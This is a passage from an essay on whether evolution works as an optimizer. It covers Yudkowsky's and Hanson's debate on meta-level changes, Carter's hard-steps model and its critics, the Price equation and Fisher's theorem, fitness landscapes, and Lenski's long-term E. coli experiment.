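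He allows three exceptions before humans: cells bundled genes together, DNA separated the storage of information from chemical work, and sex began to shuffle genes. He thinks any smart programmer would come up with such ideas within ten minutes, but that they had large effects because selection began as an accident and was extremely inefficient. After such a change, he writes, "everything proceeds faster from there". Dates might confirm or contradict that claim.

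### Slope, resources and efficiency

*Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, breaks the speed of optimization at any moment into slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is how many of the designs near the current one are better, and by how much. Resources are what the search uses, such as the individuals in a population. Efficiency is the return on those resources, and it depends on how the optimizer works. Sex would change efficiency. A mutation that lets a species digest a new food could raise its resources, because more individuals can live in the same place. So an object-level change like this can also speed up evolution without altering its rules.

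Yudkowsky guesses that speed grows with the logarithm of population size, until the population is large enough to explore all the nearby mutations. He says that he is eyeballing this rather than doing the mathematics. A short calculation supports him if, as he supposes, the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, with small benefits common and large ones rare. If the average benefit is *s*, the best of *N* useful mutations has an average benefit of

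*s* (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*) ≈ *s* (ln *N* + 0.58).

If useful mutations have an average benefit of 1%, the best of a thousand has a benefit of about 7.5% and the best of a million about 14.4%, so the best mutation is not quite twice as beneficial when there are a thousand times as many.

The logarithm fits large populations, where many useful mutations compete at once. In a small population, each useful mutation may spread or vanish before the next appears, so doubling the population doubles the supply of these mutations and should double the speed. Yudkowsky notes that laboratory experiments could test his guess, but eyeballing the fossil record could not.

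The guess is about the speed of optimization at one moment. If the population stays the same size and the designs near each improved design are as promising as those near the previous one, total optimization grows steadily over time. It stops growing when the genome holds as much information as selection can maintain against mutation.

### Which events changed the rules?

*Life's Story Continues* gives a verdict, sometimes very short, on each event that usually appears in histories of early life.

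| Event | What it changed, according to Yudkowsky | Did it change the meta level? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Molecules inside one boundary share a fate and keep the products of their chemistry, which makes division of labour possible | "A matter of taste", though anyone who counts sex should also count cells |
| DNA | The molecule that stores information no longer has to do chemical work, and accurate copying lets genomes hold more | Yes, through accuracy, and perhaps through the size of the new search space |
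| Filamentous prokaryotes and single-celled eukaryotes | Nothing he finds notable ("Meh, so what") | No effect mentioned |
| Sex | Recombination becomes part of the process | Yes, the "archetypal" case |
| Multicellular animals | Cells with identical genes specialize under central control, which opens a huge region of the search space | Not particularly |
| Neurons | One side of a large moving body can communicate with the other, which may have made such bodies possible | No; brains grew more sophisticated without changing the nature of evolution |

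He has the most trouble with DNA. He suggests that anything that restructures the search space so drastically should perhaps count as a meta-level change, and says his abstractions are "already breaking down". By that standard, multicellular animals should count too, since he says they opened a huge region of the same space.

A stricter rule would count only changes to how mutation, recombination or selection works. Sex and accurate copying clearly qualify. Cells qualify if changing the unit that selection acts on counts as changing how selection works, but then multicellular bodies qualify too. Neither rule gives Yudkowsky's answers. He could defend them only case by case, but a later test needs a rule that does not depend on knowing how large each event's effects were.

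He also seems to dismiss eukaryotes too quickly. Every version of the major transitions framework that Herron compared includes them, and a commenter on the post objected that mitochondria supply the energy for much larger genomes.

### Hanson's predictions

Hanson replied in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*. He complained that Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory and had offered no theoretical argument for it, but he thought that it made testable predictions. He took it to mean that innovations on three levels determine how fast capability grows, in decreasing order of importance:

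1. a new dominant optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture
2. an improvement to the protected workings of an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing or science
3. an object-level innovation that opens the way to others

The start of natural selection and the start of human culture should then coincide with the largest jumps in growth rates. Cells, sex, writing and science should coincide with much smaller jumps, and all other innovations with even smaller ones.

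For the distant past, Hanson used a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filamentous prokaryotes (3.5), single-celled eukaryotes (1.8), sexual eukaryotes, marked with a question mark (1.1), and multicellular animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five belong on his second level and none on the first. Human culture, which belongs on the first, seemed to him far less noticeable in the record than any of the five.

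Hanson had better data for the recent past. Growth rates rose by similar factors with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, whereas the theory seems to require a much bigger rise for humans. The theory also seems to imply that writing caused farming and that scientific thinking caused industry. Hanson found both claims implausible. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

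Hanson concluded that the data did not strongly support the ranking. He granted that meta-level innovations are probably stronger, all else equal, but thought the correlation was much weaker than Yudkowsky expected.

The fossil half of this test is weak. It provides five dates but no growth rates, so it cannot rank the events by how much faster anything grew afterwards. The first replicators left no fossils, so the start of natural selection could not have appeared on the list, however important it was. Commenters also disputed that humans are inconspicuous in the record, pointing to their artefacts and to the disappearance of North America's large animals at roughly the time people arrived. Hanson's evidence on farming and industry is better, but it concerns culture, so Yudkowsky could be wrong about writing and still be right about sex.

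### When any innovation may be large

Yudkowsky answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of optimization. A new kind of wolf that spent 10% more energy a day but hunted 20% better would replace the old kind, yet the same land might then support fewer wolves. He preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He also distrusted judgments of evolution's speed based on fossils. The main animal groups seem to appear suddenly in the Cambrian, a little over half a billion years ago, but he recalled an argument that they differed much less then than their descendants do now. If so, the change looks faster in hindsight than it was.

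*Life's Story Continues* also rejects the ranking. Yudkowsky writes that object-level innovations range from small to huge, and that a huge one can lead to many others simply by opening new territory. Meta-level changes are so rare that slope accounts for most of what the fossil record contains. Progress can even accelerate exponentially without a meta-level change, for example if having more genes creates more opportunities to improve them. Meta-level changes are rare, he argues, because evolution has no foresight. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now will disappear unless it benefits its carriers within the next few.

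This answer makes the account more believable and much harder to refute. A steep slope could explain a great leap without a change of rules. If the rules changed and no leap followed, the slope may have flattened at the same time, or the effect may never have left a trace in the fossil record. Speed, slope, resources and efficiency are all unknown for the distant past, so one can always choose values that fit.

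Experiments could still count against this account. A biologist can keep two populations of the same species in identical conditions, let only one reproduce sexually, and measure how long each takes to adapt. Slope and resources start out the same, so any difference in speed would come from the rules. Yudkowsky says he would be surprised to learn that sex had no effect on the speed of evolution.

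Meta-level changes may also be less rare than claimed. One commenter pointed to the very high mutation rate in the venom genes of cone snails. If other genes control that rate, it is a change to the search process. Nobody knows how many similar cases exist, but if they are common, there would be little basis for dividing history into a few epochs.

Another comment proposed a weaker claim, that meta-level innovations may be larger on average than other innovations, while other properties, such as the amount of new search space, also predict an innovation's effects. This is sensible, but Yudkowsky lists only three cases before humans, one of which he treats as a matter of taste, and these are too few to estimate an average.

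### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

In Hanson's list, 1.7 billion years separate filamentous prokaryotes from eukaryotes, but only half a billion separate sexual eukaryotes from animals. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, no matter how hard that was. Earth is therefore not a planet picked at random, and we would have to treat it as one to conclude from these gaps that eukaryotes were especially hard to evolve, or that evolution sped up after sex evolved.

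In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out a consequence of this selection effect. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of some ten billion years. If intelligence typically took far less time to evolve than a star lasts, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it took about as long, two unrelated processes would happen to have the same timescale, which Carter found implausible. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do will usually produce them late, as Earth did. Carter accepted this last possibility and concluded that beings like humans are very rare.

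His model, now known as the hard-steps model, assumes that intelligence requires *n* steps in a fixed order on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*. Once a step becomes possible, it has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, with a different λ for each step. A step is hard if its average waiting time, 1/λ, is much longer than *T*. The probability density for the steps to happen at particular dates is

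λ<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>2</sub> ... λ<sub>*n*</sub> × (a factor close to 1).

The last factor is the chance that none of the steps happened before its given date. It is close to 1 because a hard step is unlikely to happen in any given stretch of the planet's history. The dates therefore barely affect the density, and every ordered set of dates within the habitable period is about equally likely. The result is the same as if someone had marked *n* random points on a line of length *T* and numbered them from left to right. On average such points cut the line into *n* + 1 equal pieces, so the average date of step *m* is

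*mT* / (*n* + 1).

Watson (2025) gives this formula in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. The last of the equal pieces is the time that remains after intelligence appears.

Suppose that a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and that two steps have average waiting times of 100 billion and 10,000 billion years. Only about one planet in 80,000 completes both in time. On those planets, the easier step happens on average after 1.7 billion years and the harder one 1.7 billion years later, although its average waiting time is a hundred times longer. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, had already concluded ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky that the critical steps and the time remaining after them have similarly distributed durations, but his reply to Yudkowsky doesn't mention this.

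If the hard-steps model is right, the spacing of the hard steps is almost no evidence about whether evolution's search became stronger. Suppose sex had made every later hard step ten times more likely per unit of time, but these steps stayed hard. Many more planets would then have produced observers, but the dates on those planets would look the same as they would have without the improvement.

The model's prediction about spacing agrees well with the record. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) analyses four steps. One version of the analysis assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay so for another billion years, until the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible.

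| Step | Average date for four hard steps, billion years ago | Date in this version, billion years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Eukaryotic cells | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Sex | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Intelligence | 0.04 | 0 |

All four dates are close to the model's predictions, but those predictions have standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0 billion years, so dates much further off would have fit too. Researchers also use even spacing to choose candidate hard steps. Watson, for example, argues that several of the major transitions before the first prokaryotes happened too close together for more than one of them to have been hard. A list chosen partly for even spacing can't provide much evidence that hard steps are evenly spaced.

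The estimated number of hard steps depends heavily on how long Earth will remain habitable. Carter thought that life had another five billion years and inferred one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened the remaining time to roughly one billion years, which implies more steps, and Watson (2008) gave four as the best guess. He considered this consistent with the steps being some of the major transitions. But the lists of major transitions serve another purpose, and some entries, such as insect colonies, had no part in human ancestry.

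### How rare might the steps be?

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix the number of steps and estimate how hard each one was. Their Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is a range of beliefs about the average waiting times, and updates it using the dates. They also correct for the fact that observers exist only where all the steps happened in time.

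A case with one step shows the effect of this correction. Suppose the step happened 4 billion years into a habitable period of 5 billion. With an average waiting time of 0.1 billion years, such a late date would be almost impossible. With an average of 10 billion years, it would be 85% as likely as with an average of a trillion, and raising the average further would hardly change the likelihood. The date therefore gives a rough lower limit on the average waiting time but no upper limit.

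The prior therefore determines how far the estimates extend beyond Earth's lifetime. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let each average waiting time range from a few minutes, about as long as fast-growing bacteria take to divide, to 10<sup>19</sup> years, and give every tenfold range in between equal weight. In the version that uses the four dates above, the weight on different chances of reaching intelligence in time changes as follows.

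| Chance of reaching intelligence while Earth is habitable | Weight before using the dates | Weight after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

The authors conclude that humans may well be alone in the observable universe, which has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars, provided that intelligence elsewhere needs similar steps. The result doesn't depend much on treating sex as a late and separate step. If sex appeared soon after the first eukaryotes and life began earlier, the probability that the chance is better than 1 in 100 is still only 0.27%.

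The result depends on the upper limit of the prior. If each step's average waiting time were capped at about 4 billion years, half of the weight would fall on a better than 10% chance of intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call such limits unrealistically small, because a step might require a rare combination of many elements, and they use protein folding as an analogy. A chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10<sup>285</sup> possible shapes, far too many to try at random, but real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably. No such selection had taken place before life began, which is a good reason to allow enormous waiting times for the origin of life. The argument is weaker for intelligence, because it evolved in animals that selection had been modifying for hundreds of millions of years.

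The assumption of a constant chance per unit of time is questionable for a similar reason. It treats each transition as a single lucky draw, as in blind search. Watson mentions an alternative in which complexity needs a great many innovations, each taking some time and leading predictably to the next. A billion-year delay would then be the normal time for these innovations to accumulate, not evidence that the transition was improbable. This alternative fits better with how natural selection works, but it doesn't explain Carter's coincidence, because it gives no reason for the process to take about as long as a planet stays habitable.

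Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that finding eukaryotic fossils 3 billion years old would not rule out waiting times of more than a trillion years, but that finding a second, independent origin of a step would. They therefore leave out multicellularity, which they say arose more than 40 times. A different way of reasoning about observers would also undermine their result. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. A universe with ten billion civilizations is then favoured by a factor of a billion over a universe with ten, and easy steps become likely again. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set this assumption aside because it would also favour almost any theory that posits enough observers, however bizarre.

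### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no particular reason for a long delay. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that the delay occurred because Earth was unfit for the organisms in question for most of its history. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that the hard-steps model is unnecessary, though they do not claim to have refuted it, and they concede that the five candidates are fairly evenly spaced, with gaps of about 0.84 billion years on average.

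The usual reason for calling these steps improbable is that each appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations, the first being that other lineages may have taken the same step and then gone extinct. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their plastids over a billion years ago. This long seemed a unique event, until biologists recognised that *Paulinella*, a group of amoebae, had acquired photosynthetic structures from different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that plastids had evolved twice.

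A successful lineage may also keep others from repeating its innovation. The first photosynthesisers to release oxygen could have outcompeted any later ones before the newcomers had perfected their chemistry. Life may have removed the conditions for a second origin of life by filling the air with oxygen. If so, the fact that each step happened only once doesn't show that it was unlikely. Not every critic accepts such explanations. Two biologists cited by Mills and colleagues call it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of living eukaryotes drove all similar lineages to extinction.

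Mills and colleagues explain the dates mainly by oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. From the highest permanent settlements, they estimate that people need at least 53–59% of today's level. So the air has been reliably breathable for humans for only the last 9% of Earth's history, and humans appeared rather quickly once it was. Eukaryotic cells probably needed at most 0.4% of today's level and could have evolved at any time after the first rise. The threshold for animals is unknown, and geologists dispute whether low oxygen delayed their evolution.

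This explanation works best for humans and worst for life and photosynthesis, which both arose before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesis, but estimates of their temperature range from near freezing to above 70 °C. The explanation also partly replaces Carter's coincidence with the question of why Earth took so large a share of its habitable lifetime to build up oxygen. Mills and colleagues reply that other planets might do it faster or slower, and they accept that if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, it would amount to a geological hard step. If they are right that it was not improbable, the dates mainly reflect when each kind of organism could first survive, and are again little evidence of how well evolution was searching.

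Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by running a version of their model in which two late steps could not happen until oxygen had risen. Fast rates became much more likely, but there was still a more than 60% probability that the chance of intelligence was below 1 in a trillion. As with the one-step example, the dates could not rule out extremely slow rates.

Watson combines the two approaches by keeping the hard steps, which require luck, and adding the time the planet took to respond to them. Photosynthesis began to produce oxygen roughly half a billion years before oxygen accumulated in the air, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and large animals. Such delays use up habitable time but require no luck. With 5.5 billion habitable years, of which one billion remain, the simple formula gives four or five hard steps. Subtracting 1.5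 billion years of delays reduces that to three, and Watson's own calculation gives two or three. His best candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell, with the origin of life as a possible third.

Astronomers may be able to decide between these views by using telescopes to detect gases in the atmospheres of distant planets. Watson expects that they may find planets with air like that of the early Earth, but probably none with a lasting supply of oxygen. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. But oxygen in the air requires neither animals nor intelligence, so even a clear result would not show how hard those were to evolve.

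## Does natural selection maximize anything?

We can't determine from fossil dates how well evolution searches, but we can use population genetics to describe exactly what selection does to a population in one generation. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published a theorem that is narrower than many biologists thought. They believed it showed that mean fitness always rises. If that were true, we could use mean fitness as the fixed ranking needed to measure optimization. An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes it easier to see why the theorem is narrower.

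### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

- *z* is a parent's value for the trait, *z̄* is the average over all parents, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average.
- *w* is relative fitness, a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number, so the mean of *w* is 1.
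- Δ*z* is the difference between the average trait value of a parent's offspring and the parent's own value.
- Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the parents.

The covariance is positive if parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring, so the first term is the change due to selection. The second term covers whatever makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. It therefore holds for any population, but it can't predict far ahead because, as *On Mathematical Theory of Selection* points out, the covariance in one generation does not determine the covariance in the next.

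In the invented population of cells described earlier, ab had a fitness of 1.0 and aB a fitness of 1.1. If half the cells are of each type, and *z* is 1 for aB and 0 for ab, then *z̄* is the share of aB. Mean fitness is 1.05, so the relative fitness of aB is 1.1/1.05, or 1.048. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.048 − 0.5 = 0.024. Without mutation the second term is zero, and the share of aB rises from 50% to 52.4%.

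Fisher's theorem follows when the trait is fitness itself. If *W* is the number of offspring before division by the mean, selection changes mean fitness by

Var(*W*) / *W̄*,

where Var(*W*) is the variance in fitness and *W̄* is mean fitness. In the example this is 0.0025/1.05, so mean fitness rises by 0.0024. A variance cannot be negative, and neither can this contribution. For sexual species Fisher counted only the additive genetic variance, the part that the average effects of single genes account for, because parents pass on genes but not whole genotypes.

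The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose one in ten of the offspring of aB cells mutates to ab. Selection still adds 0.0024 to mean fitness, but mutation subtracts 0.0052, so mean fitness falls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a guaranteed rise only for the case without mutation. In that case, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original genotypes is left.

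According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank 2011), essentially everyone read Fisher's theorem as a claim about how mean fitness changes over the long term, until Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 worked out what Fisher had meant. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) explains that Fisher's rate of increase uses the population's initial state as a fixed frame of reference, so it is the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes while everything that determines each variant's fitness stays the same.

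Price called it a "grave defect" that the standard of fitness keeps shifting, so that mean fitness always tends to increase yet, measured as a growth rate, generally stays close to zero. A population with a constant mean fitness of 1.05 would grow 130-fold in 100 generations, so over long periods crowding, enemies and competitors must cancel almost everything that selection adds. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that because mean relative fitness is always 1, environmental change must subtract exactly the variance in relative fitness that selection contributes.

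### When selection lowers mean fitness

Mean fitness can fall without any mutation if a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. For example, some bacteria release an enzyme that digests food outside the cell, and neighbours that make no enzyme can eat the food too. Suppose making the enzyme lowers a cell's fitness by 0.1, and every cell's fitness rises by 0.5 times the share of producers in the population.

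| Share of producers | Fitness of a producer | Fitness of a non-producer | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.395 | 1.495 | 1.396 |
| 50% | 1.150 | 1.250 | 1.200 |
| 1% | 0.905 | 1.005 | 1.004 |

Non-producers always have a fitness 0.1 higher than producers, so they spread, and mean fitness falls from nearly 1.4 to nearly 1. Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When producers make up half the population, selection adds 0.0021 to mean fitness (the variance in fitness, 0.0025, divided by the mean, 1.2). But the share of producers drops to 47.9%, which leaves less digested food for every cell and lowers mean fitness by 0.0104.

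Selection can even drive a population extinct in this way. If a predator lowers every fitness in the table by 0.2, a population of producers still grows by 20% per generation, while a population of non-producers shrinks by 20%. The predator doesn't change the difference in fitness between the two types, so non-producers still take over.

Rising mutation rates are a more speculative route to extinction. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* discusses a prediction that asexual populations could evolve ever higher mutation rates until harmful mutations destroyed them. Its own results suggest that this can happen only on a smooth fitness landscape, since mutation rates typically evolved to low values on rugged ones.

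Selfish genetic elements harm the organisms that carry them but spread because they get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. If an element lowers its carrier's fitness by 10% but enters 90% of the carrier's offspring instead of half, then while it is rare, it leaves 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 copies for every copy an ordinary gene leaves. Male house mice with one copy of the t haplotype, a variant stretch of chromosome, often pass it to more than 90% of their offspring, although two copies commonly cause death before birth or male sterility.

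A change in the environment can lower fitness before selection has had time to act, as when an antibiotic reaches bacteria that are not resistant. If resistance slows growth and the drug comes and goes, selection favours resistant bacteria when the drug is present and sensitive ones when it is absent, so there is no fixed optimum.

### Do organisms behave as if they maximized fitness?

Biologists who study animal behaviour often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximize something, and their predictions are often right. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this practice mathematically. He proposes that the maximized quantity is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. Inclusive fitness is the sum of an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of others, with each effect on another individual weighted by relatedness, which is one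 half for a full sister. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more changes its inclusive fitness by −1 + 3 × ½ = 0.5, so genes for such help can spread.

Grafen's *The formal Darwinism project in outline* (2014) connects the Price equation to an optimization problem in which an individual chooses, from the options open to it, the one with the highest inclusive fitness. If every individual has the best option, selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no available alternative could spread. If all individuals fall equally short, frequencies again stay the same, but some alternative could spread. If individuals differ in how well they do, genes change in frequency according to their covariance with success. Grafen also proves that, conversely, if selection changes no frequencies and no alternative could spread, every individual has the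 best option.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that such links do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. They relate gene frequencies to optimal choices, but they don't imply that a population will move towards the optimum or stay there. Sickle-cell disease shows how a population can settle away from the optimum. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe disease, so people with one copy do best where malaria is common. Suppose that the fitness of people with no copy, one copy and two copies is 0.9, 1 and 0.2. Gene frequencies then stop changing when one gene copy in nine is the sickle version, and only about 20% of newborns have the fittest genotype. Grafen's theorems remain true, because a variant that gave everyone the same protection could still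 spread, but such a variant may never arise.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher, argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Selfish genetic elements violate that condition. Okasha and Johannes Martens also found that evolved individuals need not behave as if they maximized Hamilton's inclusive fitness when the effects of social behaviour do not add up, for instance when two helpers together achieve more than twice as much as one.

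None of this makes the behavioural biologists' predictions wrong. Birch suggests looking for principles of maximization that hold under stated conditions, and checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. This approach is much more defensible than a universal principle. It also explains why optimality reasoning works well for questions such as how long a bird should search one bush for food, where there is little conflict within the bird and the best strategy doesn't depend much on what other birds do.

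### Selection as a form of learning

Selection also has the same mathematical form as some kinds of learning. For variants that reproduce without mutation, replicator dynamics are

*q*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of variant *i* before selection, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>′ is its share afterwards and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its relative fitness. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, becomes the same equation if *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of hypothesis *i* before the evidence arrives and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its relative likelihood. That is the probability the hypothesis assigns to the evidence, divided by the average over all hypotheses. If two hypotheses start at 50% and the evidence is 1.1 times as likely under one of them, its probability rises to 52.4%, just as the share of aB did.

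The multiplicative weights algorithm is similar. It can be used to decide how much to trust each of several advisers. It multiplies each adviser's weight by 1 + *ηℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the adviser's latest payoff and *η* is a positive learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. *Making the most of potential* shows that the algorithm becomes the replicator equation, with payoffs as fitnesses, as *η* grows without limit.

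In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Erick Chastain and colleagues applied the multiplicative weights algorithm to sexual populations under weak selection. They treated each gene as a player in a game, the gene's versions as its possible moves, and the resulting organism's fitness as a payoff that all the players share. The frequencies of the versions then change as if each gene were running the algorithm. However, *Game changing mutation* points out that they did not show that the process converges or constantly increases fitness.

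Frank generalizes the comparison to most learning algorithms, including those that train neural networks. He divides any change in average trait values (or in a model's parameters) into four parts:

Δ*θ̄* = **Mf** + **b** + ***ξ***.

Here *θ̄* is the list of average values, **f** is the slope of performance with respect to each of them, **M** rescales the response to that slope, **b** collects other systematic changes and ***ξ*** is random noise. In natural selection **M** is the covariance matrix of the traits, so a trait that varies little can respond only a little, however steep the slope. Frank also shows that selection produces the greatest immediate gain in performance of all changes that move the frequencies equally far, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

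Frank says that the Price equation is purely descriptive, since it defines fitness from the same change in frequencies that it then accounts for. The shared form is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. A mixture of two radioactive isotopes isn't learning, but it also follows the replicator equation, with an atom's chance of surviving a year in place of fitness, and the share of the longer-lived isotope approaches 100%.

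Bayesian updating also only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses, whereas adaptation depends on mutation to add new variants. If the evidence comes from an unchanging world, Bayesian probabilities usually concentrate on the hypotheses that fit that world best. But in the enzyme example the "likelihoods" depend on the current frequencies, so every step can be a correct update while the population gets worse at feeding itself.

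### Peaks that are hard to reach

Even on a fixed landscape, a population can stop at a lower peak, like aB in the invented example, because a mutation that helps in some genotypes may be harmful in others. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which biologists made all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. The five mutations can accumulate in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them.

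The biologist Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. Larger experiments are somewhat reassuring. Srivastava and colleagues report that the landscapes of a metabolic enzyme and of a protein that regulates genes both have many peaks, yet remain easy to navigate. In a model that gives every genotype a random fitness, with four possible letters at each position, an average peak can be reached by uphill steps from about 53% of all genotypes. Additional genes can also open detours. In an example from Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), a mutation in a third gene opens a way around a valley and later reverses. But even when a high peak can be reached from many genotypes, a population that could climb it may climb a lower one instead.

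Kaznatcheev focuses more on how long a climb takes. He used the NK model, in which each of *N* genes makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and the states of *K* other genes. With *K* as low as two, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to any peak, even a low one, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *N*. Some landscapes with a single peak are also slow to climb. Every genotype has a short uphill path to the peak, but a population that takes uphill steps at random will almost certainly miss it.

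In a later paper (2019), Kaznatcheev described a landscape with just 120 genes on which a population would need more seconds than have passed since the Big Bang to reach a fitness peak, even if new mutants arose and one took over every second. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the structure of such a landscape as effectively turning the mountain into a maze.

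These are worst cases, and how often they occur depends on how genes interact. If each gene's effect is independent of the others, a population with 120 genes needs at most 120 uphill steps. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, proved that climbs also stay short if genes with two versions interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, with a maximum of 7,260 steps for 120 genes. But even a fairly sparse network can make climbs very long. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed one from small groups of genes linked in a chain, and every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or even exist there, and that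 the models greatly simplify evolution. For now, the results disprove the assumption that a population on a fixed landscape must soon reach a peak, but they don't show that real populations fail to.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best evidence on whether adaptation stops in a constant environment comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how he founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, Lenski's team moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The team also freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so it can measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as their ancestor.

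*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that fitness rose quickly during roughly the first 2,000 generations, as single mutations brought large gains. Improvement then slowed. By 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria typically grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* compares two curves for these data, a hyperbola and a power law. Both rise more slowly over time, but only the hyperbola approaches a maximum. The power law fitted much better, and it accurately predicted later fitness when fitted to early data alone.

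Kaznatcheev cites the continuing gains as a sign that populations do not quickly reach a peak, and he regards the power law as consistent with a hard landscape. But Lenski's team can explain the same curve without assuming a hard landscape. In a large asexual population, lineages with different useful mutations compete and most of them lose, and a given mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already well adapted. The curve alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations. The populations had not come near a limit on fitness after 50,000 generations, but one could still exist.

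A population that gains competitive fitness doesn't necessarily do better by itself. *The stagnation paradox* quotes the experiment's finding that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger. Selection had improved the bacteria's ability to displace competitors, which is all it directly favors.

One population also gained a new ability. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present, and for over 30,000 generations no population did. National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* recounts that the team noticed something odd in one of the 12 flasks in 2003. Bacteria there had begun to feed on citrate, and the population grew much larger.

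Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population to find out whether the change had needed one extremely rare mutation or had depended on earlier ones. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, so by about generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one mutation that made citrate use easier to evolve. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) stresses that two populations can be about equally fit and still differ in what they can evolve next. Ranking populations by current fitness misses this difference, which may affect later evolution more than a few per cent of growth rate does.

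### Evolving programs one step at a time

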